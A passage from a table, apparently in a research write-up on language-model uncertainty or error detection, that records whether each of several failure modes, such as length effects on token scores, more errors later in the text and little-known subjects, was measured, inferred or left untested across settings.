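| Length effects on token scores | Poor selection by averages measured in one small model; dilution inferred | Length trend measured on one-sentence summaries; dilution inferred | Inferred |
| Grouping whole texts by meaning | Weak results measured; cause inferred | Weak results measured on one-sentence summaries; cause inferred | Inferred |
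| Samples that cover different content | Measured by changing the prompt | Inferred | Inferred |
| More errors later in the text | Measured; confidence by position untested | Measured; confidence by position untested | Untested |
| Little-known subjects | Measured | Untested | Untested |
| Gap between a fact alone and in a passage | Measured on passages about Wikipedia topics | Untested | Untested |
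| Copied text that looks certain | Untested | Inferred | Inferred |
| Weaker ranking after reasoning | Untested | Untested | Inferred from exact-answer tasks |
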